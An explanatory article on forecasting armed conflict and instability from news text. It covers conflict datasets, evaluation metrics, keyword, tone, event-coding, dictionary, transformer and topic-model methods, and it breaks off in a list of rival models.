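# Predicting Armed Conflict and Political Instability from News: What Text Can Show and Which Other Indicators Are Needed

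## What exactly is being forecast, and how is a forecast judged?

Conflict forecasting means estimating, from data available today, how likely a country or a smaller area is to suffer political violence in the coming months or years. Political scientists and economists build most of the forecasts with statistical models, hoping that governments and aid agencies will act on them before violence starts. Many of the models use news because it covers nearly every country, new articles arrive daily, and reporters may notice rising tension well before any fighting. Researchers have argued for more than a decade over how much news improves the forecasts. To follow that argument, readers need to know what researchers count as a conflict, when they say one has begun, and how they judge forecasts.

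Most countries have no armed conflict in any given year, although it is common in the world as a whole. Much of the field relies on counts from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a research group in Sweden. For 2025, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) reports 65 armed conflicts involving a state, the most since the series began in 1946, and about 244,600 deaths from organised violence of every kind. Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) places all 65 conflicts in just 35 countries. This concentration explains much of why forecasting is hard, and some of why it looks easier than it is.

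### Who counts the deaths, and what they count

UCDP defines an armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties fight, at least one of them the government of a state, and at least 25 people die in battle within a calendar year. It classes the conflict as a war if battle deaths reach 1,000 in a year. Battle deaths include civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment. UCDP keeps separate lists, each with its own 25-death threshold, for fighting between groups that are not governments (non-state conflict) and for the deliberate killing of civilians (one-sided violence). The total for 2025 covers all three categories, with one-sided violence accounting for about 76,500 of the deaths.

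Pettersson (2026) acknowledges in the *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* that a fixed threshold produces some odd results. Thirty deaths between June and September count as a conflict, but thirty between November and February may not, because neither calendar year reaches 25. The dataset leaves out two rebel groups whose fights with the government kill 20 people each, but includes one group whose fight kills 25. In Northern Ireland, a single bomb at Omagh in 1998 was enough to put the conflict over the threshold for the year. In Eritrea, the first battle deaths came in September 1961, but the yearly toll did not reach 25 until three years later, so a forecast of armed conflict there in 1962 would have been scored as a false alarm.

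Yearly totals are too coarse for a monthly forecast, so UCDP also publishes a list of individual events since 1989. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident with at least one direct death at a given place and date. Each event has a low, a best and a high estimate of the number of deaths. UCDP publishes the final list once a year and releases provisional "candidate" events every month, some of which it later removes while adding others.

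The other large data set comes from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit organisation founded by the political scientist Clionadh Raleigh. ACLED covers a much wider range of events. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and it records riots, arrests, peace agreements and peaceful protests by as few as three people, as well as battles, explosions and attacks on civilians. It publishes weekly and leaves users to decide which events amount to a war. Both organisations work largely from news reports.

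ACLED and UCDP can record very different amounts of violence in the same place. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, compared the two for Nigeria in 2020 and found that ACLED recorded far more violence in the centre and north-east, which qualitative accounts describe as the hotspots of fighting between farmers and herders. They chose ACLED for their model of communal violence. A researcher studying organised rebellion might reasonably choose UCDP, whose rules exclude much small-scale violence. Accuracy scores for models that use different datasets are not comparable, because the models forecast different things.

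### Onset, incidence and escalation

*Incidence* means that there is conflict in a place during a given period, whether new or ongoing. *Onset* means that conflict starts in a place that was at peace in the previous period. *Escalation* is a rise in violence above its recent level, by a threshold that each study sets. *Political instability* is a broader category that includes civil war, coups, violent changes of regime and mass unrest. Some models estimate the number of deaths instead of predicting whether one of these events will occur.

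Onset is the hardest of the terms to define, because it depends on how long a country must have been at peace before new violence counts. *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) offers a choice of one, two, three, five, ten or twenty years. The versions of the data it describes also differ on whether a country already at war with one rebel group can have an onset with another. One version allows this, while another excludes it because the country no longer counts as at risk, so a second rebellion is not recorded as an onset even if it starts on the far side of the country. Several of the studies that matter most for news forecasting single out the *hard onset*, a start of violence after more than 60 months of peace.

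Hard onsets get special attention because of the *conflict trap*, the tendency of countries that have had violence to have it again. War damages economies and weakens political institutions, which makes another war more likely. The trap makes one part of the forecaster's job fairly easy. In *ViEWS*, a paper on a public forecasting system of that name, Hegre, Allansson and colleagues (2019) tested a deliberately crude baseline for Africa. They scored each country by the share of months in which it had conflict between 1990 and 2014, and never updated the score. For 2015 to 2017, these scores ranked a month of conflict above a month of peace about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

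That forecast contained no information about when the risk in any one country rose or fell. It captured only differences between countries in how likely conflict was. A model can rank DR Congo above Botswana every month for twenty years, and be right every time, without helping a diplomat decide whether this is the month to send mediators. A high score over all countries and months together may come almost entirely from these differences between countries. Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, argue that prediction is hard because the outbreaks a prevention policy most needs to foresee, those in previously peaceful countries, are rare and give a model few examples to learn from.

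### Units, horizons and honest tests

Every forecast refers to some unit of place and time. Older studies mostly used the country-year. A country-month treats each country in each month as a separate case, so 170 countries over ten years give 20,400 cases. The grid cell is a still finer unit, a square of half a degree of latitude and longitude, drawn without regard to borders and roughly 55 kilometres on a side at the equator. Mittermaier and Gottwick note that forecasts become more uncertain as the unit gets smaller.

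The *horizon* is how far ahead the forecast looks. ViEWS forecasts each of the next 36 months in two ways. The first fits a separate model for each distance, so that one model links today's data to conflict a month from now, another to conflict two months from now, and so on. The second simulates a possible outcome for next month, treats it as though it had happened to forecast the month after, and repeats the whole run many times. Forecasts become less accurate further ahead. In the country-level test by Hegre and colleagues, the chance of ranking a case of conflict above a case of peace fell from about 98% in the first six months to about 95% in the second and third years.

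A flexible model can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. The standard remedy is an *out-of-sample test*, in which researchers build the model on one stretch of years and score it on later years that were not used to build it. Hegre and colleagues estimated their models on 1990 to 2011, adjusted the probabilities and chose their warning threshold on 2012 to 2014, re-estimated the models on both periods together, and scored them on 2015 to 2017. However, a researcher who tries enough designs will find one that happens to suit the held-back years, so a forecast recorded before the events is safer evidence. There are still few evaluations of such forecasts. *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021) is one, and compares predictions from 2011 with the conflicts that occurred up to 2018.

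### Why a good-looking score can mean mostly false alarms

Most models produce a probability for each case. To turn these probabilities into warnings, someone picks a threshold and issues a warning for every case above it. Suppose a test covers 10,000 country-months, and a conflict begins in 100 of them. The model correctly flags 80% of the onsets and wrongly flags 20% of the peaceful months.

| | Conflict begins | Peace continues | Total |
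|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 1,980 | 2,060 |
| No warning | 20 | 7,920 | 7,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *true positive rate*, also called *recall*, is the share of onsets that the model warned of (80 out of 100, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of peaceful months that it flagged (1,980 out of 9,900, or 20%). *Precision*, the share of warnings that prove right, is just under 4% (80 out of 2,060), even though the other two rates sound respectable. A ministry that acted on every warning would act about 26 times for each onset it responded to.

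Precision is low because peaceful months outnumber onsets by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false warnings than correct ones. This does not necessarily mean the model is flawed. To reach 50% precision while still catching 80 onsets, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 20% to about 0.8%. Precision would also be higher if the model were predicting incidence, meaning whether a month has any conflict in it. If 2,500 of the 10,000 months did, the original detection rate of 80% and false positive rate of 20% would yield 2,000 correct warnings and 1,500 false ones, for a precision of 57%. This is one reason to check whether an impressive result concerns onset or incidence.

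Even at 4%, a warning is useful. Only 20 of the 7,940 months without a warning bring an onset, about a quarter of one per cent, so an onset is some fifteen times as likely in a flagged month as in an unflagged one. Whether that justifies acting on a warning depends on the action. With about one onset for every 26 warnings, it is reasonable to phone an embassy after each warning but not to deploy troops.

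Several measures summarize such a table in one figure. *Accuracy*, the share of all cases that the model got right, is 80% here. It is close to useless for rare events, because a model that never warned of anything would reach 99%. *F1* combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which stays low when either is low. It is 0.07 in the example. The *Brier score* needs no threshold. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for conflict and 0 for peace, and lower is better. It also makes forecasts of rare events look better than they are. A forecaster who gave a 1% risk for every month in the example would score 0.0099, close to the perfect score of zero.

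The most common measure in the literature is the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random case of conflict above a random case of peace, which is the percentage given above for the frozen forecast and for the different horizons. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model in the example would normally have an AUC of at least 0.8 despite its 4% precision, because the AUC doesn't take into account how many peaceful cases there are for every violent one.

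The area under the *precision-recall* curve, or AUPR, does take account of how rare conflict is. The curve plots precision against recall over the same range of thresholds, and random guessing earns an AUPR equal to the share of cases with conflict. AUC and AUPR can differ widely. For the combined ViEWS model, Hegre and colleagues reported nearly identical AUCs for countries (0.956) and grid cells (0.948), but the AUPR was 0.869 for countries and 0.277 for cells, where conflict is much rarer. They gave priority to the AUPR because they judged that users care more about finding violence than about confirming peace. Model comparisons should include both measures and the base rate.

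### From early warning to monthly forecasts

Peace researchers already regarded prediction as a core task in the early 1970s, and Hegre and colleagues trace the academic warning systems to a proposal by Andriole and Young in 1977. The Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Argentine invasion of the Falklands in 1982 increased interest in forecasting by setting off debates about why nobody had given warning, and humanitarian agencies wanted to know where the next refugees would come from. After the Cold War, and above all after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, early warning became a higher international priority. In the United States, the State Failure Task Force, later the Political Instability Task Force, tried to forecast political crises two years ahead and found that models with a few strong variables did about as well as elaborate ones. Meanwhile, other researchers were developing software to extract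 events from news reports, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA later backed a crisis warning system, ICEWS, with separate models for the start, continuation and end of conflicts.

Academic journals were slower to accept prediction. Hegre and colleagues date the change to a 2010 article by Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, after which prediction joined the mainstream of peace research. Public forecasts followed. ViEWS has published monthly forecasts since June 2018, at first only for Africa. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) describes conflictforecast.org, a website with monthly forecasts for more than 170 countries and about 65,000 grid cells. These forecasts are based mainly on news text and are designed to predict sudden outbreaks in peaceful countries. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste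 and Hegre, 2024) reports that existing systems differ considerably in design, but that the countries they rank as most at risk are largely the same. This overlap is expected given the conflict trap, and it is little evidence of whether any of the systems can predict a new war.

### The dispute over news

One side holds that news carries early signals found nowhere else. *Saving Human Lives* (2014), a survey of what complexity science can offer to policy, draws on work by the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux, who searched a huge newspaper archive for items that mentioned countries alongside words suggesting tension. The number of such items tended to rise well before wars between states broke out, and it gave earlier warning than existing models even after allowing for regime type, relative power and military spending. Unlike those factors, which change slowly, news coverage can shift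 overnight.

The opposing view is that news mostly records what is already known. When a border clash gets heavy news coverage, the deaths soon appear in the UCDP data too, and a model that already includes them may gain nothing from the coverage. Mittermaier and Gottwick found a similar pattern with other data. Measures of climate and governance improved their forecasts of communal violence in West Africa, but made no real difference once the forecasts included past violence. They advise suspicion of any new input that seems to improve forecasts greatly. However, they did not test news, and they consider text one of the most promising ways to improve short-term forecasts, because data on past violence cannot signal a conflict with no earlier violence. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) raises a more modest objection, that changes in the volume and topics of reporting usually provide a signal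 only at the country level.

The two sides would make much the same forecast for DR Congo. They disagree about countries where news coverage has varied over the past ten years even though no conflict deaths were recorded in any month.

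## How is news turned into numbers that a model can use?

A statistical model cannot use a newspaper article as it stands. It needs a table of numbers, usually with one row for each country in each month, so researchers have to reduce thousands of articles to a few *text features*, such as the share of articles that mention fighting. The methods differ mostly in how much of the text they keep. The simplest count words from a short list and ignore everything else, while the newest feed whole passages to a language model. A sentence about two invented countries helps to show what the simpler methods keep and lose:

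> Soldiers from Arland killed three Borvian border guards in a clash on Monday, and Borvia threatened Arland with retaliation.

### Counting keywords

Chadefaux (2014), in *Early warning signals for war in the news*, turned his newspaper search into a weekly index of tension. According to *Saving Human Lives*, which he co-wrote, he searched Google's archive of over 60 million pages for words including "crisis", "conflict", "clash", "fight" and "attack". Each match raised the country's score for that week. He repeated the search for 167 countries and every week from 1902 to 2011.

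The invented sentence contains "clash" and the names of both countries, so it would add one to Arland's score and one to Borvia's. The index would not record who attacked, the three deaths or the threat. A report that the two countries had settled a "conflict" over fishing rights would count the same. In a real example from 1914, the New York Times reported that the British foreign secretary was seeking a conference to avert a general conflict and that France and Italy agreed. This match raised the scores of France and Italy, although the report was about an attempt to keep the peace. Such a match can still help with forecasting, because governments seek conferences to avert war when war looks likely.

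Chadefaux tested the index on wars within and between countries, using only information available at the time of each forecast. It improved on existing methods in both AUC and Brier score, and it gave warning more than a year before wars between states and six months before civil wars. He reports that he could predict a war in the next few months with "up to 85% confidence", which is a best case and leaves out false alarms. The figures in an earlier abstract of the paper are easier to interpret: the forecasts caught over 70% of large wars and raised false alarms in 16% of observations. If an observation is one country in one week, that is about 27 false alarms a week across 167 countries, in a period with about two new wars a year.

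Besides the number of items each week, *Saving Human Lives* uses weekly growth and how widely the number varied over a year. Growth is this week's items divided by one plus last week's, so a rise from 4 items to 20 gives 20/5, or 4. The estimated risk of a war between states in the next three months rose with both growth and variation. The proposed explanation is that war follows failed bargaining. Because a settlement remains possible until the very end, journalists' expectations diverge as the crisis deepens. This is plausible, but the counts alone cannot confirm it.

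A raw count also rises when newspapers print more articles. A later keyword index, the Geopolitical Risk index of the economists Caldara and Iacoviello, avoids this problem by using the share of articles that match. Its historical version covers three newspapers since 1900, and it spikes around the two world wars, at the start of the Korean War and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) compares the index with a validation sample and finds that it substantially underestimates risk, because many articles about rising tension lack the required keywords. The size of this undercount may change as newspapers' vocabulary changes over a century, which would be a bigger problem for forecasters than a constant undercount.

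### Scoring tone

Tone scoring uses far more of the words in an article. The researcher starts with a list of words marked as positive or negative, subtracts the number of negative words in each text from the number of positive ones, and divides by the total number of words. If the list marks "killed", "clash" and "threatened" as negative, the invented sentence has three negative words and no positive ones among its 19 words, so it scores −3/19, or about −0.16. A sentence about an earthquake could easily get the same score, but tone can separate good news from bad news about the same dispute, which a keyword count cannot do.

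The best-known attempt to forecast unrest this way is *Culturomics 2.0*, a 2011 paper by Kalev Leetaru. He used the Summary of World Broadcasts, a British monitoring service that now covers news from more than 130 countries. *Here is the political weather forecast* (Ball, 2011) reports that in early 2011 the tone of news about Egypt fell to a level it had reached only once before in three decades. Coverage that mentioned President Hosni Mubarak was the most negative of his almost 30 years in power. News about Tunisia and Libya showed similar lows. The tone of news about Saudi Arabia also dropped in March 2011, but no further than in other recent years, and the monarchy survived.

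Leetaru made all these claims after the events. The paper came out in September 2011, months after the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt had lost power, and the press release, *'Culturomics 2.0' forecasts human behavior by supercomputing global news* (2011), describes the work as "retroactively predicting" the Arab Spring. Leetaru also claimed that news coverage pointed to the area of Pakistan where Osama bin Laden was hiding, but American forces had already killed bin Laden there in May. Leetaru told Ball that he did not expect such methods to give the time and place of a riot, and that their value was in warning of changing moods and greater vulnerability to a shock. Chadefaux, whom Ball also interviewed, welcomed the paper but pointed out that early signs are much easier to find when you know where to look.

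Some details of the results make the hindsight problem worse. Egypt's one earlier low did not lead to a revolution, so a forecaster who acted on tone would have had one false alarm and one success. Ball also mentions that the tone of the whole archive had been getting steadily more negative for 30 years, so part of any one country's decline in tone may have had nothing to do with that country. In the figures accompanying the GDELT Project's *Culturomics 2.0*, the point for January 2011 covers the 1st to the 24th, ending the day before mass protests began in Egypt. By then a bomb had killed more than twenty people at a church in Alexandria and Tunisia's president had fled, so coverage of Egypt would probably have been grim that month even if no uprising had followed.

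### Coding events

Event coding keeps some of the grammatical information that is lost in word counts. For each sentence, software records who did what to whom, when and where. TABARI, an open-source program widely used in political science, looks up names in a list of actors and verbs in a list of actions, then uses word order to identify who acted and who was the target. It classifies the action under CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which has 20 main categories and more than 300 specific types, ranging from public statements to mass violence. Many researchers merge these into four classes: verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict.

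| Actor | Action | Target | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arland, military | Fight | Borvia, border guards | Material conflict |
| Borvia, government | Threaten | Arland | Verbal conflict |

These records show who did what to whom, and they distinguish a threat from an attack. They omit the three deaths, because CAMEO codes the kind of act and not its toll, and they don't show that Borvia's threat was a response. Researchers lose more detail when they combine the records into a monthly figure. One common method gives each type of event a score between −10 for a military attack and +10 for the most cooperative acts, then takes the average. A month with one massacre and many rounds of talks can have the same average as a month of mild quarrels.

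*Saving Human Lives* gives another reason to prefer counting words to coding events. The absence of an event can matter as much as an event, and a small incident can be more alarming than a large one. Journalists writing at the time can judge an incident in context, whereas a coding scheme assigns it to a category fixed in advance. This objection is fair, but a keyword count captures the journalists' judgement only crudely, through the number of articles they write.

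Event coding can also supply the outcomes that a model forecasts, rather than the predictors. For his doctoral dissertation, *Can We Forecast Conflict?*, Leetaru (2013) used 4.7 million articles from Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press and the Chinese agency Xinhua, covering about 30 years. Researchers had generally run TABARI on only the first sentence of each article to save computing time. Leetaru ran it on the full text and obtained more than 29 million events, about six per article. He then trained a simple classifier, which compares new text with past examples, to forecast events from the language of the coverage. He started with Xinhua's reports on Egypt, then extended the work to other agencies and countries, to protests alone, and to weekly forecasts.

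This was a more serious test than *Culturomics 2.0* because it did not start from three revolutions that everyone knew about. It still used only past news, and Leetaru concludes cautiously that even rudimentary models of this kind "may have significant forecasting potential". The same three agencies supplied both the language and the events, so a model could do well just by learning which stories an agency was likely to keep covering. An independent count of deaths or protests would be a better check.

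Few researchers now build their own event database, because three large ones have been available for download:

- **GDELT**, which Leetaru launched in 2013 with the political scientist Philip Schrodt, has the widest coverage. It uses CAMEO, goes back to 1979, machine-translates news from dozens of languages and adds new records every 15 minutes. It also gives a tone score for the articles.
- **ICEWS**, the Pentagon's warning system, also uses CAMEO, but it draws on a narrower set of sources and does more to remove duplicate reports of the same event. Its public data start in 1995 and end in April 2023.
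- **POLECAT** replaced ICEWS. It has its own scheme, PLOVER, which cuts CAMEO's 20 categories to 16 and records details such as the form of a protest separately. Language models classify the sentences, in place of the long lists of verb phrases that people had to write and update by hand.

POLECAT has replaced ICEWS, but forecasters cannot simply feed its data into a model trained on ICEWS, because a change in the numbers might reflect the new categories and software rather than a change in the world. All such software also makes mistakes, such as recording one clash several times.

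### Learning the words from the death counts

Keyword lists and tone lists depend on somebody's judgement about which words matter. In *Introducing an interpretable deep learning approach to domain specific dictionary creation*, Häffner and colleagues (2023) instead used data to identify those words. They took about 14,000 reports from CrisisWatch, a monthly bulletin in which experts at the non-profit International Crisis Group summarise events in more than 70 trouble spots. They matched each report to the number of deaths that UCDP recorded in that country in the same month. Then they trained a neural network to estimate the logarithm of the number of deaths from how often each of 3,000 common words and 1,000 word pairs appeared.

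To get from the network to a dictionary, they measured how much the estimate changed when a word became slightly more frequent. In symbols, if *f* is the network's estimate and *x* is the frequency of a word, the weight of the word is

*w* = ± √( average of (∂*f*/∂*x*)² over all reports )

Squaring stops positive and negative effects from cancelling out, and the sign of a word's weight shows whether the word goes with more or fewer deaths on average. The finished dictionary has 1,100 terms. A report's score is the sum of the weights of the dictionary terms in it, divided by the number of words left after very common ones are removed. In the paper's worked example, the report on Afghanistan for September 2003, "kill" has a weight of 1.56, "civilian" 1.28 and "border" −0.77. The positive weights add up to 25.46 and the negative ones to −3.72, and 90 words are left, so the score is 21.74/90,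 or about 0.24.

The word "tension" also appears in that report, with a weight of −0.58. This dictionary treats it as a sign of fewer deaths, while a keyword index would treat it as a sign of danger. Both can be right, because experts may write about tension mostly in months when people are not yet killing each other. The word would then be a poor measure of present violence but possibly a good warning of future violence. Häffner and colleagues matched reports to deaths in the same month, so their dictionary measures current violence. A forecaster would have to retrain it on later deaths to predict future violence.

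They tested the dictionary on reports from 2021, which they had not used in training. They scored the estimates by R², the share of the variation in deaths that the estimates account for. A model that always guesses the average scores 0. The table gives the results. ConfliBERT, a language model trained on text about conflict, estimated the deaths directly. All the other estimates came from a random forest, a standard statistical method.

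| Text method | R² |
|---|---|
| Learned dictionary | 0.64 |
| ConfliBERT | 0.60 |
| Wordscores (places texts on a scale between reference texts) | 0.50 |
| Vader (tone) | 0.40 |
| CAMEO event scores | 0.39 |
| Harvard IV-4 (tone) | 0.29 |
| Wordfish (places texts on a scale without reference texts) | 0.00 |

The methods fitted to conflict deaths did much better than those built for general use, which is a good reason to distrust off-the-shelf tone scores. The best method's lead over ConfliBERT was small, and ConfliBERT had the higher correlation with logged deaths (0.79 against 0.74). The comparison may also understate how well event coding works. Event-coding software looks for an actor, an action and a target, but CrisisWatch uses clipped sentences that name no attacker, such as "Four Afghans working for Danish NGO killed on 8 September". The software probably works better on ordinary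 news prose. Even the best method tended to overestimate deaths in quiet months and underestimate them in violent ones. Häffner and colleagues suggest using text to supplement other indicators.

The dictionary was built from text with the names of places and people removed, so that its scores would not simply reflect which countries are violent, but some names were missed. Its two most negative words are "Preval" and "prince". René Préval was twice president of Haiti, and "prince" probably comes from its capital, Port-au-Prince, so the network seems to have associated Haiti with few deaths of the kind UCDP counts. "Plateau", among the ten most positive words, is also the name of a Nigerian state with a history of communal killings. Some of the dictionary's accuracy may therefore come from identifying the place a report covers, which is of little help in forecasting when violence will rise.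 Names also need to be removed from the text used for topic models, which sort words into recurring themes.

### Reading whole passages

All of these methods except ConfliBERT either treat a word the same way wherever it appears or rely on fixed lists of phrases. A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's language models, represents each word by numbers that depend on the words around it. "Killed" therefore gets different numbers in a report of an ambush than in a report of a bill that parliament killed. In *From Newswire to Nexus*, Mihai Croicu and Simon Polichinel von der Maase used transformers to forecast directly from news text, without first reducing it to word counts. They also made forecasts for pairs of armed actors, such as a government and a rebel group, instead of for countries, arguing that these groups, not squares on a map, decide to fight.

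Croicu and von der Maase began with 2.16 million articles from 2015 to early 2023 that contained words such as "kill", "wound" or "massacre". UCDP's staff had already used some of these articles to record deaths, so they matched headlines to identify which pair of actors about 55,000 of the articles concerned. They trained ConfliBERT on these examples to recognise the pair, then used it to label the rest. This gave about 274,000 articles for the 25 pairs with the most coverage. They then joined extracts into a long digest for each pair and month, combining accounts of fighting with articles on the same pair that did not report deaths.

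The models had to predict whether violence between the two sides would be rising, falling, level or absent. These states were defined by the slope of a smooth curve drawn through the logarithm of monthly deaths. This task is harder than predicting whether there will be any violence, because a model gets no credit for predicting that a bloody conflict will stay bloody. The models were trained on text up to the end of 2021 and tested on the next 15 months. The baseline drew at random from the states each pair had been in over the last 12 months of training data.

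One month ahead, the transformer DeBERTa scored almost twice as high as the baseline on both F1 and average precision (AUPR). Three months ahead it was less stable but still clearly better, and at six months it was barely ahead. The researchers had expected this decline, since news is mostly about the present and the near future, and what it says about later periods is largely speculation. Adding the articles without deaths to the digests helped a little at most horizons. Mistral 7B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as DeBERTa, did worse than the baseline at every horizon, and the researchers could not establish why. It is a small language model from 2023, so its result is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

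The paper also reports that DeBERTa forecast rising violence better than falling violence, with AUPRs of 0.60 and 0.45 one month ahead in the version with shorter digests. It attributes the gap to the search terms, which pick up killings and tend to miss negotiations. A simpler explanation is that rising violence was more common in the test cases. Violence was rising in 51% of them and falling in 33%, so random guessing would have given AUPRs of 0.51 and 0.33. DeBERTa improved on guessing by 0.09 for rising violence and about 0.13 for falling violence, so it was arguably better at forecasting falling violence.

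Some of DeBERTa's settings were tuned on a small random sample from the test period, so the test was not entirely blind. More importantly, all 25 pairs were already in the news for fighting when the test began. The result is therefore good evidence that text helps to forecast changes in a well-reported war over the next few months, but it provides no evidence about hard onsets, where there may be no named armed group to search for.

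### Choosing between the methods

The scores for the CrisisWatch dictionary and DeBERTa are not comparable, because the dictionary was tested on estimating deaths in the same month from expert summaries, and DeBERTa on forecasting changes in violence from agency reports. *Text as Data for Crisis-Early Warning* (Walterskirchen, 2026) compares several methods on the same task: a conflict dictionary, two tone dictionaries, a method that places texts on a scale, topic models that change over time and a transformer. Walterskirchen, who also co-wrote the paper on the CrisisWatch dictionary, recommends considering different methods depending on which texts are available and which other predictors the model already has.

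How useful a text feature is probably depends on the model's other predictors. A dictionary that mainly measures how many people are dying now could be very useful where death counts arrive late or not at all. If a model already has last month's deaths, a cruder feature that detects threats or failed talks might add more.

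## What is the best evidence that news predicts when conflict starts?

The best evidence comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (2018), in which the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used only text from three newspapers to forecast whether a conflict would start in a country in the following year. They tested separately how well a forecast picks out dangerous countries and how well it picks out dangerous years. To their knowledge, nobody had separated the two in this way before. The line of work behind conflictforecast.org began with this study.

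### From 700,000 articles to fifteen numbers

Mueller and Rauh collected every article published between 1975 and 2015 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Economist that had the name of a country or its capital in the title. For the Economist, they also searched the opening paragraph. This gave them about 723,000 articles on 185 countries. They removed very common words and reduced the rest to their stems, so that "army" and "armies" both became "armi". About 900,000 different words and short phrases remained.

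A regression on a few thousand country-years cannot use 900,000 predictors. Mueller and Rauh did not want to choose the important words in advance, as keyword and tone methods do, so they used a topic model, *latent Dirichlet allocation* (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in 2003.

In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A conflict topic gives "attack" and "troop" high probabilities and "hotel" a tiny one. An article is a mixture of topics. A report on a football match that turned violent might be 70% sport and 30% conflict. The model assumes that every article came about like this:

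1. Draw the article's mixture of topics at random.
2. For each word, pick a topic at random, with the chances given by the mixture.
3. Pick a word at random, with the chances given by that topic.

Nobody writes this way, but the assumption allows an algorithm to work backwards from the words to the topics. The version that Mueller and Rauh used starts by assigning every word in every article to some topic. It then goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each of them, using this rule:

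chance of topic *k* ∝ (share of topic *k* that consists of this word) × (share of the article's other words in topic *k*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and small constants keep any probability from being exactly zero. Suppose an article contains the word "charge", which could refer to soldiers or to a trial. The word makes up 0.5% of a justice topic and 0.1% of a conflict topic, and the article has 10 other words in the justice topic and 60 in the conflict topic. The weights are 0.5 × 10 = 5 for justice and 0.1 × 60 = 6 for conflict. If these are the only two candidates, the probability that "charge" is assigned to the conflict topic is 6/11, or about 55%. After 1,000 rounds, words that often appear in the same articles are mostly in the same topics.

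LDA ignores word order, so it would detect soldiers, killing and a threat in the invented sentence about Arland and Borvia, but not who attacked whom. Researchers also have to name each topic themselves, based on its most common words, and the name may not fit all of them. When Blei and colleagues ran LDA on 16,000 Associated Press articles, the topic they called "Education" included "school" and "teachers", but also "Haiti" and the names of two Haitian leaders of the 1980s.

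Mueller and Rauh set the number of topics at 15. In the version estimated on text up to 2013, they labelled three as conflict topics, and the others included justice, economics, tourism and sport. Their online appendix (Mueller and Rauh, 2017) gives the example of a New York Times report from March 1991 about an exiled Libyan prince who had promised to send a force of dissidents to fight Muammar Gaddafi. The model assigned 27% of the report to one of the conflict topics and 4% to tourism.

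The last step combines the articles into one share for each topic, country and year:

topic share = (words on the topic + 3.33) / (all words + 50)

The added numbers amount to 50 imaginary words spread evenly over the 15 topics. They barely change the shares for a country with plenty of coverage. But if a country had only one 300-word article in a year, and 27% of it was about conflict, the conflict share would be (81 + 3.33)/350, or 24%. Less coverage moves each topic's share closer to 1/15, or about 7%.

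The average country had about 120 articles a year, but the number ranged from one to more than 5,500. Newspapers published almost 70 more articles than usual about a country in the year before a conflict. Mueller and Rauh deliberately excluded this increase by using each topic's share of the coverage rather than the number of articles.

### Why a country can look safer just before a war

Democracies have fewer civil wars than other countries, so a regression over all countries and years links a higher democracy score to a lower risk of war. Within a single country, however, Mueller and Rauh found that the score tended to be higher when war was near. A forecast based on the differences between countries would therefore give a lower risk as the score rose just before a war.

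This example is an illustration, since serious models use democracy scores more carefully. But the same thing can happen with a more elaborate measure. The Fund for Peace, an American non-profit, publishes a fragility index that combines many factors. Just before the upheavals of 2011, the scores for Syria, Libya and Egypt were falling, towards greater stability.

The textbook remedy is to give each country its own constant, called a *fixed effect*. For topics, the regression is

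*y*(*i*, *t*+1) = α + β(*i*) + γ · θ(*i*, *t*) + error

Here *y* is 1 if a conflict starts in country *i* in the year after *t* and 0 otherwise, θ is the set of topic shares, and γ is the set of weights on them. The fixed effect β(*i*) accounts for permanent features of the country that make it more or less prone to conflict. The regression therefore estimates γ from changes within countries, which solves the problem with the democracy score.

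Using the fixed effects in the forecast creates another problem, because they are high for countries where conflicts have started before and low for countries where none has, and these differences are large compared with the changes in risk from year to year. Mueller and Rauh therefore made two forecasts from the same regression. The *overall* forecast is α + β(*i*) + γ · θ, and the *within* forecast leaves out the fixed effect β(*i*), giving α + γ · θ.

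A simplified case shows how the fixed effect can lower the forecast for a country that has never had a conflict. Suppose only one kind of alarming news exists, and it adds 10 percentage points to the risk of conflict in the next year. Such news appears every other year in country A and once in ten years in country B. Neither has had a conflict so far. Because A has stayed peaceful despite so much bad news, the regression gives it the lower fixed effect, −5 points against −1 for B. When alarming news next appears in both, the overall forecast is 5% for A and 9% for B, although A is the more dangerous country. The within forecast is 10% for both.

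Mueller and Rauh simulated this problem 100 times with 146 countries. On average, the overall forecast ranked countries about to have their first conflict roughly 100th, while the within forecast ranked them above 70th. For countries that had already had a conflict, the overall forecast was a little better, with an average rank of 34 compared with 39 for the within forecast.

### Topics against rival models

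To test their forecasts, Mueller and Rauh estimated the topics and the regression on all data up to 1995 and forecast 1996. They then added a year of data and forecast 1997, and so on up to 2014. Re-estimating the topics each time kept the vocabulary current, whereas a fixed keyword list would have become outdated. Between 1995 and 2015, for example, "serb" and "gulf" dropped out of the 50 most common terms in one conflict topic, while "insurg" and "taliban" entered.

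They forecast two kinds of onset within states: armed conflict, and civil war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. They then rebuilt five published models and put them through the same procedure:

- rainfall, for about 40 African countries
- natural disasters and membership of the UN Security Council (a stand-in for changes in foreign aid), combined with the strength of political institutions
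- economic and political variables, including type of government, child mortality, discrimination against minorities and conflict in neighbouring countries
- ICEWS event data, together with some of the same political and economic variables
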